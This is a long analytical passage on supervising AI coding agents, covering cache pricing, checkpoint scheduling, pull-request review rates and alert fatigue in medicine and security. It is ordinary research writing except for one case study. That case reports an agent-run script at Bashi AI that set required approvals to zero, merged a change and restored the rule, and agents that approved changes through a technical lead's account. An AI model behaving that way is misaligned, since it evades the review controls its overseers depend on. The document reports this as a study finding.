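Another user, recca0120 (2026), checked their own records in *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs* and found the change in calls made by subagents, which are secondary agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. On March 5, all of these calls used the one-hour cache. The next day 74% did, and over the following month the share varied between 6% and 97%. By April 9 it was zero, according to a follow-up by recca0120 (2026).

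Meanwhile, subscribers complained that their usage allowances ran out too fast. Some on the Pro plan got only two prompts in five hours, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Adjusts Claude Code Cache Settings Amid User Quota Issues*. Sean Swanson, a user, objected that a five-minute cache lifetime did not suit long sessions with a lot of history. Anthropic replied that the change should not increase costs. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, argued that the shorter lifetime was cheaper for subagents because their calls were often one-offs. According to *Claude Code Prompt Caching*, a page of notes on the feature, Anthropic explained in April of that year that Claude Code chose a lifetime for each kind of request based on how likely it was to be resumed, and that the expected savings were small.

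Both sides could be right, because they were talking about different requests. Compared with the five-minute cache, the one-hour cache costs an extra 0.75 times the base price for every token written. In return, each pause of between five minutes and an hour saves the difference between rewriting and reading, which is 1.25 − 0.1 = 1.15 times the base price for every token in the conversation at that point. The longer lifetime is cheaper when

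1.15 × (conversation length at each such pause, added up) > 0.75 × (all new text written)

A subagent that works straight through has no such pauses, so the left side is zero and five minutes is always cheaper. In a conversation with a person, a single ten-minute pause justifies the hour if it comes after the conversation has reached about 65% of its final length, as when someone stops to read the agent's work near the end of a task.

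It is hard to tell how much the cache lifetime contributed to allowances running out quickly, because other things changed at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reported the company's view that the main causes were tighter limits at busy times and very long conversations. Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named a bug as another cause. On March 26, the company had tried to make it cheaper to return to a session after more than an hour by deleting the model's older reasoning once, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and because each deletion changed the conversation, the cache no longer matched. The bug can't explain anything before March 26. Anthropic fixed it on April 10 and reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23.

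### Summarizing the conversation while the user is away

For subscribers within their plan's allowance, Claude Code now requests the one-hour cache for the main conversation and the five-minute cache for subagents. Customers who pay by the token through an API key (a credential for using the model directly) get the five-minute cache for both unless they change the setting. Subscribers who exceed their allowance and pay for extra use also drop to five minutes. Writing to the five-minute cache costs less, but a user who pauses for ten minutes to read a diff pays for the whole history again.

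In October 2026, Anthropic added a feature for people who stay away longer. After about 54 minutes without activity, Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary, just before the one-hour cache expires. According to *Claude Code Prompt Caching*, the conversation must have at least 200,000 tokens and a one-hour cache, the user must be working in an interactive terminal, and the computer must be awake. The feature also needs settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic, so it doesn't run for people who have turned off telemetry. It is on by default, but users can turn it off.

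Summarizing the conversation before the cache expires saves money because the model has to read the conversation to summarize it, and reading cached tokens is cheap. In the commercial records studied by Chang and colleagues, the average summary took about 5,000 output tokens. On Opus 5.5, that would cost $0.10, plus $0.04 to read 200,000 cached tokens. Rebuilding the one-hour cache after it expired would cost $1.60.

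But the agent continues from the summary alone. It may no longer have the exact text of an error message, or a restriction the user mentioned once, such as "leave the customer table alone". A developer who comes back from a long meeting to approve the next step may not know what is missing. Anything written in the project's instruction file is safer, since Claude Code reloads that file from disk after summarizing. Users can also request the summary themselves before leaving and specify what to keep. On a difficult debugging job, keeping the full record seems worth $1.60.

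### The interrupted person

People often turn to something else before the agent needs them. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research finding that a delay of one or two seconds preserves a person's train of thought, while attention tends to break at around ten seconds. Its own experiment used delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds before the model's first word. Users of agents wait much longer. In the *TraceLab* logs, the median request took 38 seconds and the average 4.3 minutes.

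Many developers fill this time by starting another agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced users of parallel sessions at a Microsoft research organization, half of them PhD interns. Eight typically ran three sessions at once. The usual reason for starting another session was waiting for the first. Users then had to keep track of which window belonged to which task, and they sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or needed an answer. One user, who ran five or six sessions at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

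The same researchers built a tool to help with this, ParallelPilot, and tested it in a controlled experiment. It has a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on each other, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting for the user. Sixteen developers completed matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool, in balanced order. With it, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest point. They also reported that they switched contexts less and needed less effort to keep track of the agents, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

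However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard makes it easier to find the agent that needs an answer, but the developer still has to work out the answer.

The experiment tested the three parts together and relied on participants' own reports of switching, so it doesn't measure the time lost to a single interruption. If getting back into the email takes even one minute, a five-second permission prompt costs $1.50 in lost concentration and $0.125 in reading time. On Opus 5.5, answering at once to save the five-minute cache would then cost more than letting the cache expire and answering after finishing the email.

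### Faster agents and more of them

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that an agent called CowPilot took an average of 93.1 seconds on standard web tasks, while the person's interventions took 23.9 seconds, about a fifth of the combined time. If the agent were five times as fast and the interventions took just as long, they would account for more than half.

Vendors already sell speed separately. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly on Opus 5.5, for twice the normal token price. Take a one-hour task in which the agent works for 40 minutes and waits for the user for 20. At best, fast mode would cut the agent's work to 16 minutes and the whole task to 36, saving 24 minutes at double the token price. Cutting the wait from 20 minutes to five would save 15 minutes at no extra charge for tokens. A faster agent could also have done more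 work in each minute it spends waiting.

Parallel sessions can fill the waiting time up to a point. Suppose each agent works for 4.3 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of a person's attention. Someone who moves from one agent to the next without a break can keep (4.3 + 1.5) ÷ 1.5, or just under four, agents busy. If it takes another half minute to remember what each agent was doing, the number falls to about three. If the agents then become twice as fast, it falls to about two. Anyone who still runs four will keep some of them waiting, and an extra minute spent reading one agent's diff will delay the others too.

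When a person takes a break from several conversations at once, the conversations' caches expire at the same time. A ten-minute break from four conversations of 200,000 tokens each, on Opus 5.5 with five-minute caches, adds $3.84 to the bill. A subscriber with one-hour caches would pay nothing extra for the same break.

### Approving from somewhere else

A product can also send the request to the user's phone or a chat application. The agent must then be able to stop for any length of time and resume where it left off. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal-agent system in which a component collects the agent's permission requests and questions and pauses the work until the user answers. The user can approve, deny or modify an action. The agent receives a denial as a message, so it can try something else, and receives the answer to a question as a tool result.

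This saves the developer a trip back to the desk, and an answer within two minutes comes before even a five-minute cache expires. But the request may now arrive during dinner, and the developer has to judge a database command without the code in front of them. If they leave it until morning, they can check it properly, but the agent sits idle overnight and the cache expires. Restarting then adds at most $1.56 on Opus 5.5, about what a minute of the developer's working time costs. Unless someone needs the result that evening, it is usually cheaper to let the agent wait.

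The product could also keep the cache from expiring by sending a small request every few minutes, which Zhu and colleagues suggest for long pauses. Each request would cost about $0.04 for the same conversation on Opus 5.5. With a five-minute cache, this would be cheaper than a $1.00 rewrite for pauses of up to nearly two hours, which is enough for a dinner break but not for an overnight wait.

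## Checking every step, at checkpoints or at the end

Each time an agent stops for review, a person has to read something and the agent usually has to wait. A single check at the end therefore takes the least time if the agent has made no mistakes. But suppose it misread the shop's payment code in its second step and spent half an hour building on the error. The developer then has to find the step that went wrong, explain the problem and wait while the agent redoes most of the job. Checking more often limits the loss to the work done since the last check, but the developer will spend time on some checks where there is nothing to fix.

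In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model to find the best compromise between checking every step and checking only at the end. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for jobs such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, and one participant said that if every step needed checking, they would "rather do it myself".

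When an agent went wrong, participants usually went through the same four stages. They checked whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to do instead, and waited while it redid the work from that step onward.

### The expected time of a schedule

The model calculates how long all this takes on average for a given schedule of checks. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The check always takes some time. If every step since i is right, the user only has to get from j to the end. If not, the user inspects the steps after i one by one until the first wrong one, step m, and corrects it. The agent redoes steps m to j, and the calculation starts again from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. In symbols:

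T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j, and each t is the time that one stage takes. P(i, j) is the chance that steps i + 1 through j are all right, which is the product of their success rates. F(i, m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one after step i, which equals P(i, m − 1) × (1 − p_m), where p_m is the success rate of step m. V(i) is the expected time remaining after step i on the best schedule, which is the smallest T(i, j) over all j.

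A program finds the best schedule by working backwards. When no steps remain, V is zero. When only the last step remains, there is just one place to check, so the expected time is easy to calculate. For the last two steps, the program can use that result to compare one check with two. It continues this way until it reaches the first step.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The time spent explaining corrections doesn't affect the comparison, because the user has to correct every error on any schedule. The chance that all five steps succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.32, so a single check at the end finds an error 68% of the time.

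With only step 5 left, the check takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, which adds one unit to inspect it, one to redo it, and then the same expected time again, because the agent may fail a second time:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 = 1.53

When only steps 4 and 5 are left, checking after each one takes 3.06 units on average, while checking once at the end takes 2.39. One check at the end is also enough for the last three steps. But the agent gets at least one of the first two steps wrong 51% of the time, so an early check is worthwhile. Solving the recursion back to step 1 places the checks after steps 2 and 5.

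| Checks after | Expected time, not counting the first run |
|---|---|
| Steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 8.3 |
| Every step | 9.0 |
| Step 5 only | 9.7 |

In the paper, the best next checks lead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5. This matches the calculation if the first number in each pair is the step about to start. If the first number is the last step the user verified, this would mean checking after steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, which takes longer.

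The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. If every step in the example succeeded 95% of the time, a single check at the end would take 2.8 units, compared with 3.1 for the best schedule with an extra check. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the user should check after nearly every step if the success rate is 70% or lower, and only at the end if it is 99%. The exact position of the checks matters less. In their simulations, checks at random steps did almost as well as the best schedule, as long as the average number of checks was about right.

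### Testing the model on people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants did each type of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

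Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but they slowed the task by 4.5% when the error came late. This is a good reason to check early, perhaps before the first step. Early errors often come from misunderstanding the goal, which plan approval can reveal, and people reject plans more often than single actions.

The 13.54% probably overstates what users would save on average. The researchers planted an error in every pair of trials they compared and left each participant's one error-free trial out of the comparison. At the success rates they assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs the extra checks only add time.

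Most of the time checkpoints saved was time spent waiting for the agent to redo its work. Participants spent an average of 22 seconds per task on diagnosis, and checkpoints reduced that by 17%, or about four seconds. Total time spent confirming went up, although each confirmation was 38% shorter because there was less to look at. Participants had nothing else to do while they waited, but someone who is writing emails in the meantime might prefer a longer wait to an extra interruption.

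Finally, the model assumes that a check always finds the error. In the researchers' first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as an error, such as when the agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Missing an error is especially harmful under this scheme, because the user marks the steps as verified and later diagnosis starts after them. Participants in the main experiment also had good reason to pay attention, since six of their seven trials contained an error. People who supervise a more reliable agent for months may check less carefully.

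### Checking only the finished work

Many developers still do most of their checking at the end by reading the diff, which they can do without delaying a command. But the diff leaves out whatever the agent did outside the code, and the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to think that developers who read diffs carefully make up for this by checking actions carefully before approving them.

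Developers who regularly inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and requests to read secrets. But only 20% of all respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did. If nobody looks at the log, an action that doesn't change the code will probably go unnoticed.

Approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. But the survey also suggests that late review makes code harder to reject. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

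### How many changes get a second reader

Developers often submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can discuss before someone merges it into the shared code. GitHub shows who commented on or approved each public pull request, so researchers can count how many get a human reviewer.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 agent-written pull requests merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026. All were in public projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users). In 44.3% of cases, nobody other than the author had reviewed the change. The share was 12.5% for Cursor and 66.7% for Claude Code, though the sample for each agent is small.

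*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In the history of 2,860 public projects, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for human-written changes was about 14%.

The two results are compatible because the studies define review differently. Agarwal and colleagues count the developer who launched the agent as a reviewer if that developer joined the discussion, and Amplifying does not. When Agarwal and colleagues looked for a second person, they found one in about 25% of agent-written changes and 48% of human-written ones, averaged across projects and over the whole period.

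Both definitions have some merit. A developer who reads an agent's code did not write it, so they may notice things an author would overlook. But they did write the instructions, and if those were wrong, code that follows them may still look right to the developer.

Comparing different projects can also be misleading. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, merged or not, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers. But in projects where both agents and people wrote pull requests, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Much of the lack of human review may therefore be due to which projects agents work in.

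Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared five projects where nearly all the agent-written changes came from the coding agent Devin. Among pull requests without another party's approval, 12% of agent-written ones were merged, against 61% of human-written ones. The human authors merged most of their unapproved changes themselves. Among approved pull requests, about 95% of both kinds were merged.

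At the startup Bashi AI, by contrast, agents used people's accounts. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) checked 263 changes that entered the company's main code in October 2026, when its rules required approval from someone other than the author. Every change had such an approval, but in 71 cases (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid one through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. Anyone counting approvals on GitHub would have classed all 71 as human review.

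### How closely people read the changes

Comments are the usual measure of how carefully someone has read a change, but they give conflicting results. Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on 50.2% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

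These findings may all be correct, since a few long discussions can raise the average even if most changes get no comments. The extra comments may also include instructions to AI agents. In the projects that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were such instructions, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes.

According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code were aimed at understanding the code, compared with 17% of those on agent-written code. Reviewers may have tried less hard to understand the agent's work, or seen little point in asking the agent why it had done something.

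*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. They approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, and their comments on particular lines fell by 22% between their first and last reviews. The agents may have improved during those months, which could have justified less scrutiny.

Reviewers may leave no comments on code they have read, whether a person or an agent wrote it. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced an automated reviewer.

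Reading every line may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed usually read much, but not all, of each diff and left the line-by-line reading to agents. Both said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed.

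People also seem to read more carefully where mistakes would matter more. Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Willison reports that the Claude Code team reviews critical changes by hand and relies increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". This is roughly what the break-even condition implies they should do. But none of these studies measured how many harmful faults got through, so they can't show whether reviewers chose the right changes to read.

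### When a late check is good enough

A late check can work well if the user can still undo the mistake. An extra check earlier in the task is worth making only if

p × d × (L_late − L_early) > c

where L_late is the loss if the user finds the error at the end and L_early the loss if they find it now. Suppose 5% of the agent's code edits are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and finding one late adds $2 of rework. The expected saving from an early check is $0.05, which is less than the $0.125 cost of five seconds of a developer's time. A late check recovers none of the restaurant deposit, so at the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the user should still check before the agent pays.

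Tools such as version control and backups reduce the loss when an error is found late. Version control stores earlier states of the code, so a developer can return to the last good one. A backup does much the same for a database, but restoring last night's copy of the shop's database would also erase every order placed since then. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more good work may be lost in undoing it.

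A test environment avoids this by having the agent work on a copy of the shop, with invented customers and payment cards that charge nobody. The developer can examine the result before applying the change to the real shop. The copy has to be realistic, because a command that works on tidy invented records may fail on ten-year-old real ones. It also has to be separate, because if it still uses the shop's live email service, real customers may receive the test messages.

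Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. Of the 175 responses, 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, such as saved states and isolated test environments, while 66% mentioned agents doing the work reliably.

Working copies also let a team put its required check at the point where changes take effect. On October 14, one of the agents in Manji's study merged seven pull requests into working copies of the code in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval was for an earlier version and tests on the new version had not started. The main code was still protected, because GitHub required a new approval and a passed test before the combined change could enter it. The engineer who gave that approval had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files to review.

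This arrangement protects the main code only if the agent can't turn the rule off. Two weeks earlier, a script run by an agent at the same company had set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the rule ten seconds later.

Undo helps much less when an action affects someone outside the user's control. A second email can correct the first, but it can't make the recipient forget it. The restaurant or the bank may refund a payment, but the user can't make that decision for them. After a leak, the developer can replace a stolen password but can't take back files that somebody has already copied with it, and customers can't easily change their leaked home addresses. Zhou and colleagues, whose model counts only time, suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

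A product can sometimes postpone the irreversible step of a task. The agent can save an email as a draft, or fill in a booking form and leave the user to submit it. The user can then check the message or the date along with the rest of the finished work, while it can still be changed.

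## How attention falls as requests repeat

Zhou and colleagues calculated their checkpoint schedules by assuming that a check always finds the error. This is more plausible for the day's first permission prompt than for the fortieth, which the developer may allow without reading the command. Health researchers call this alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings or requests that come often and seldom matter.

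Attention may fall as requests repeat for at least three reasons. One is overload, where people face too many decisions, or too much information at once, to work out which requests deserve attention. Another is habituation, where the brain responds less to something it has met many times, even if the person is rested and has time. People may also reasonably ignore requests because they have learned that the requests rarely matter.

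The right remedy depends on the explanation. An overloaded user needs fewer or simpler requests. A break or a different-looking request might help a habituated user, even if the number of requests stays the same. Neither remedy would help much if a user has correctly concluded that the requests aren't worth reading, but that user might start reading again if more of them mattered. All three explanations can apply to the same click, and much of the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

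### The cost of looking for rare harm

Suppose one permission prompt in 500 is for a harmful action, and each prompt takes ten seconds to read. The user then spends 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, for each harmful action found, even with perfect detection. The time increases if the user misses some:

| Harmful prompts | Reading time per harmful action caught, if the user catches all of them | If the user catches half | If the user catches a tenth |
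|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 8 minutes | 17 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 1 in 500 | 83 minutes | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14 hours | 28 hours | 139 hours |

At $90 an hour, 83 minutes cost $125. By the break-even condition, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cause an average loss of more than $125, or $250 if the user catches half of such actions.

Users won't learn to be careful from experience, either. Someone who allows every prompt without reading it is right 99.8% of the time. The chance of having seen no harmful prompt is 82% after 100 prompts and still 37% after 500. Even a user who has allowed something harmful may not find out until much later, or may never connect the damage with the prompt.

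So it can be reasonable to stop reading prompts to run tests or list files. The same arithmetic doesn't justify ignoring a prompt to change the customer database, where the loss could be thousands of dollars. But telling the two kinds of prompt apart takes some attention, so a user who has stopped looking at prompts will allow both.

### Testing overload against habituation

Prescribing software has a similar problem. It may warn a doctor that a new drug could interact with one the patient already takes, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. Many systems also show reminders about vaccinations, screening and other routine care.

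In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues examined whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they have grown used to them. The study used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013.

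If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted fewer alerts when they had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeats (alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year). If habituation was the cause, they should have responded well to a new reminder at first and then less and less.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, while the number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. The 30% drop is relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders were repeats.

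The evidence for habituation was much weaker in this test. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and only one of them peaked early and then fell. It was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined slowly, and the other three had no clear pattern.

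This is good evidence that clinicians who get more reminders ignore more of them, but it doesn't establish that the extra reminders are the cause. The study compared clinicians with one another, and those whose patients trigger many reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which goes against a simple overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients caused this result.

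The effect of repeats is also consistent with clinicians responding reasonably. A doctor who considered a reminder in March and decided against it has little reason to reconsider it in June, unless the patient's condition has changed. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it.

The evidence against habituation is weaker than the evidence for overload. Six reminders are not many, and the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 a year, so a new one may have looked familiar from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

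### When overriding an alert is the right decision

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Some of the studies also assessed whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by having pharmacists or doctors compare patients' records with clinical guidelines. In those studies, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

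A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show carelessness. In one of the reviewed studies, doctors treating outpatients overrode 69% of drug-allergy alerts, and every override was appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but only 29% of those overrides were appropriate, so the doctors ignored a lot of good advice.

Sometimes the software is wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined two years of alerts about very severe interactions at a Belgian teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts, even though each override required a written reason and a password. Half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners prescribed together. In most of these cases, the doctor was replacing one with the other, but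 the software flagged prescriptions that came within a week of each other, so it warned about drugs the patient would never take at the same time.

Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. Suppose the reviewed overrides were typical, the pharmacists missed nothing, and every alert the doctors accepted was worth accepting. Then about 15% of all alerts mattered, and the doctors acted on roughly four fifths of those without the pharmacists' help. Doctors who override 88% of alerts could therefore still be paying fairly good attention, if most alerts are false.

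But better alerts solve only part of the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 36 primary care practices in the Boston area, where a hospital group had spent years removing unhelpful drug-interaction alerts. Prescribers still overrode 60% of the alerts that remained. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 158 of those overrides inappropriate. Some put patients at risk of seizures, heart problems or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

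Even an appropriate override could lead to poor care. In 121 of these cases, the prescriber had a good reason to continue and promised to monitor the patient, but according to the records, the monitoring took place in only 43. Because the researchers chose the prescribers who overrode warnings most, these shares probably overstate the problem among prescribers in general. But they show that people can ignore important warnings even in a system with relatively few false alarms.

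Removing useless alerts can also make attention appear to improve when it hasn't. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant alerts. Suppose the hospital had dropped half of its alerts, and pharmacists would have overridden every one of those. The share of alerts they accepted would have doubled from 7% to 14%, matching the observed change, without anyone reading more carefully.

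People who dismiss alerts quickly may not feel fatigued. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites described what happens when an alert appears. Sometimes they didn't notice it, and sometimes they recognized it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. Many considered dismissing alerts this way efficient and not at all tiring. They did get tired when an alert took a lot of effort to understand or act on.

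Recognizing alerts quickly is risky because two alerts may look alike but mean different things. One doctor described knowing that an alert was irrelevant but forgetting which drugs it mentioned. Others said they became more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but returned to the habit when nothing else went wrong.

The doctors complained when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when many came at once, and more so when they were busy. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They also learned from their colleagues' example which alerts to click through. A new employee who watches an experienced developer allow one command after another may learn to do the same before seeing many prompts of their own.

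### Habituation to security warnings

The strongest evidence for habituation comes from studies of computer security, where researchers have controlled what people see and how often. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) first tested habituation with a brain scanner and an eye tracker. For five days in a row, 15 people lay in the scanner, looked at images of security warnings and other software, and rated how severe each warning was. They saw each warning four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in color, animation or some other detail.

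Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell as the warnings repeated. Participants' eyes also stopped at fewer points on each image, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Participants also saw new images each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from ordinary tiredness. Both measures of attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance.

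A person who looks at a warning less closely may still make the right decision, so the researchers also ran a three-week experiment outside the laboratory. They asked students to install and rate three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked to charge a credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

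The data cover 102 students. At first, they rejected 87% of the risky requests. After three weeks, the rate was 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% for those whose warnings changed.

Overload is an unlikely explanation, because students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. False alarms are also an unlikely explanation, because more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. Students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, which would make ignoring the warnings partly reasonable. But that can't explain the gap between the groups, because the researchers assigned students to the two kinds of warning at random and both groups faced the same consequences. The 21-point difference is therefore good evidence that a familiar appearance by itself reduces attention.

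Agent users may be more vulnerable to this than the students were, because a permission prompt usually looks the same whether the command lists files or deletes them. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also gave less attention to security warnings they had never seen. This can happen even if they know the difference between the two. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. This spread may also help explain why Ancker and colleagues found no early peak for most of the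 new reminders.

### Warnings that people heed

People still heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in everyday use. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software or fraudulent websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's.

The browsers also warned users when they could not connect securely to a website. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users continued past 70.2% of these warnings and Firefox users past a third. The users of the two browsers may have differed, but such a large gap suggests that the design of the warning mattered.

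Most people see malware warnings only occasionally, and they can usually do without the website they were trying to visit. A developer who denies an agent's command may have to find another way to finish the job. Even so, the browser results make it hard to argue that people will click through any warning, regardless of what it says.

In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt considered how long a browser should remember a user's decision to ignore a warning about a website's connection. They argue that if the user believes the warning is a false alarm, showing it again makes the browser seem less trustworthy without making the user any safer. The same probably holds for an agent that asks ten times in an afternoon to run the same harmless test. The tenth approval adds no information, and it reinforces a habit of approving that may carry over to a different command.

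### What agents' approval rates can show

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts as of March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company said most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but took the high rate as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

Users may well have been approving requests without paying attention, but an approval rate can't prove it. If one prompt in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else will approve 99.8% of prompts. A user who approves 97% rejects 15 prompts in 500, and at least 14 of those are harmless. These rejections need not be mistakes, since people also reject a command when it is pointless or when they have thought of a better way to do the job.

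Two users who each reject 15 of the 500 requests have the same approval rate, even if only one of them reads the requests. That user reads every request and rejects the harmful command along with 14 clumsy ones. The other presses the wrong key 15 times and has a 3% chance of stopping the harmful command.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Rejections fell from 35 in 500 to 15 in 500, which may reflect growing fatigue. The agent might also have become better at choosing commands, or the users and their tasks might have changed. Neither figure counts actions that users had already told Claude Code to run without asking, so a change in those rules would also affect the rate.

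Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users therefore don't approve everything the agent proposes. But the difference doesn't show that they read permission prompts too carelessly, because a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision, while a command to run the tests is either needed or not.

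The approval rates do show how seldom a prompt changes what the agent does. At a 97% approval rate, a user answers about 33 prompts for every one they reject. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read, the user spends five and a half minutes reading per rejection, and most rejections probably prevent nothing worse than a little wasted work.

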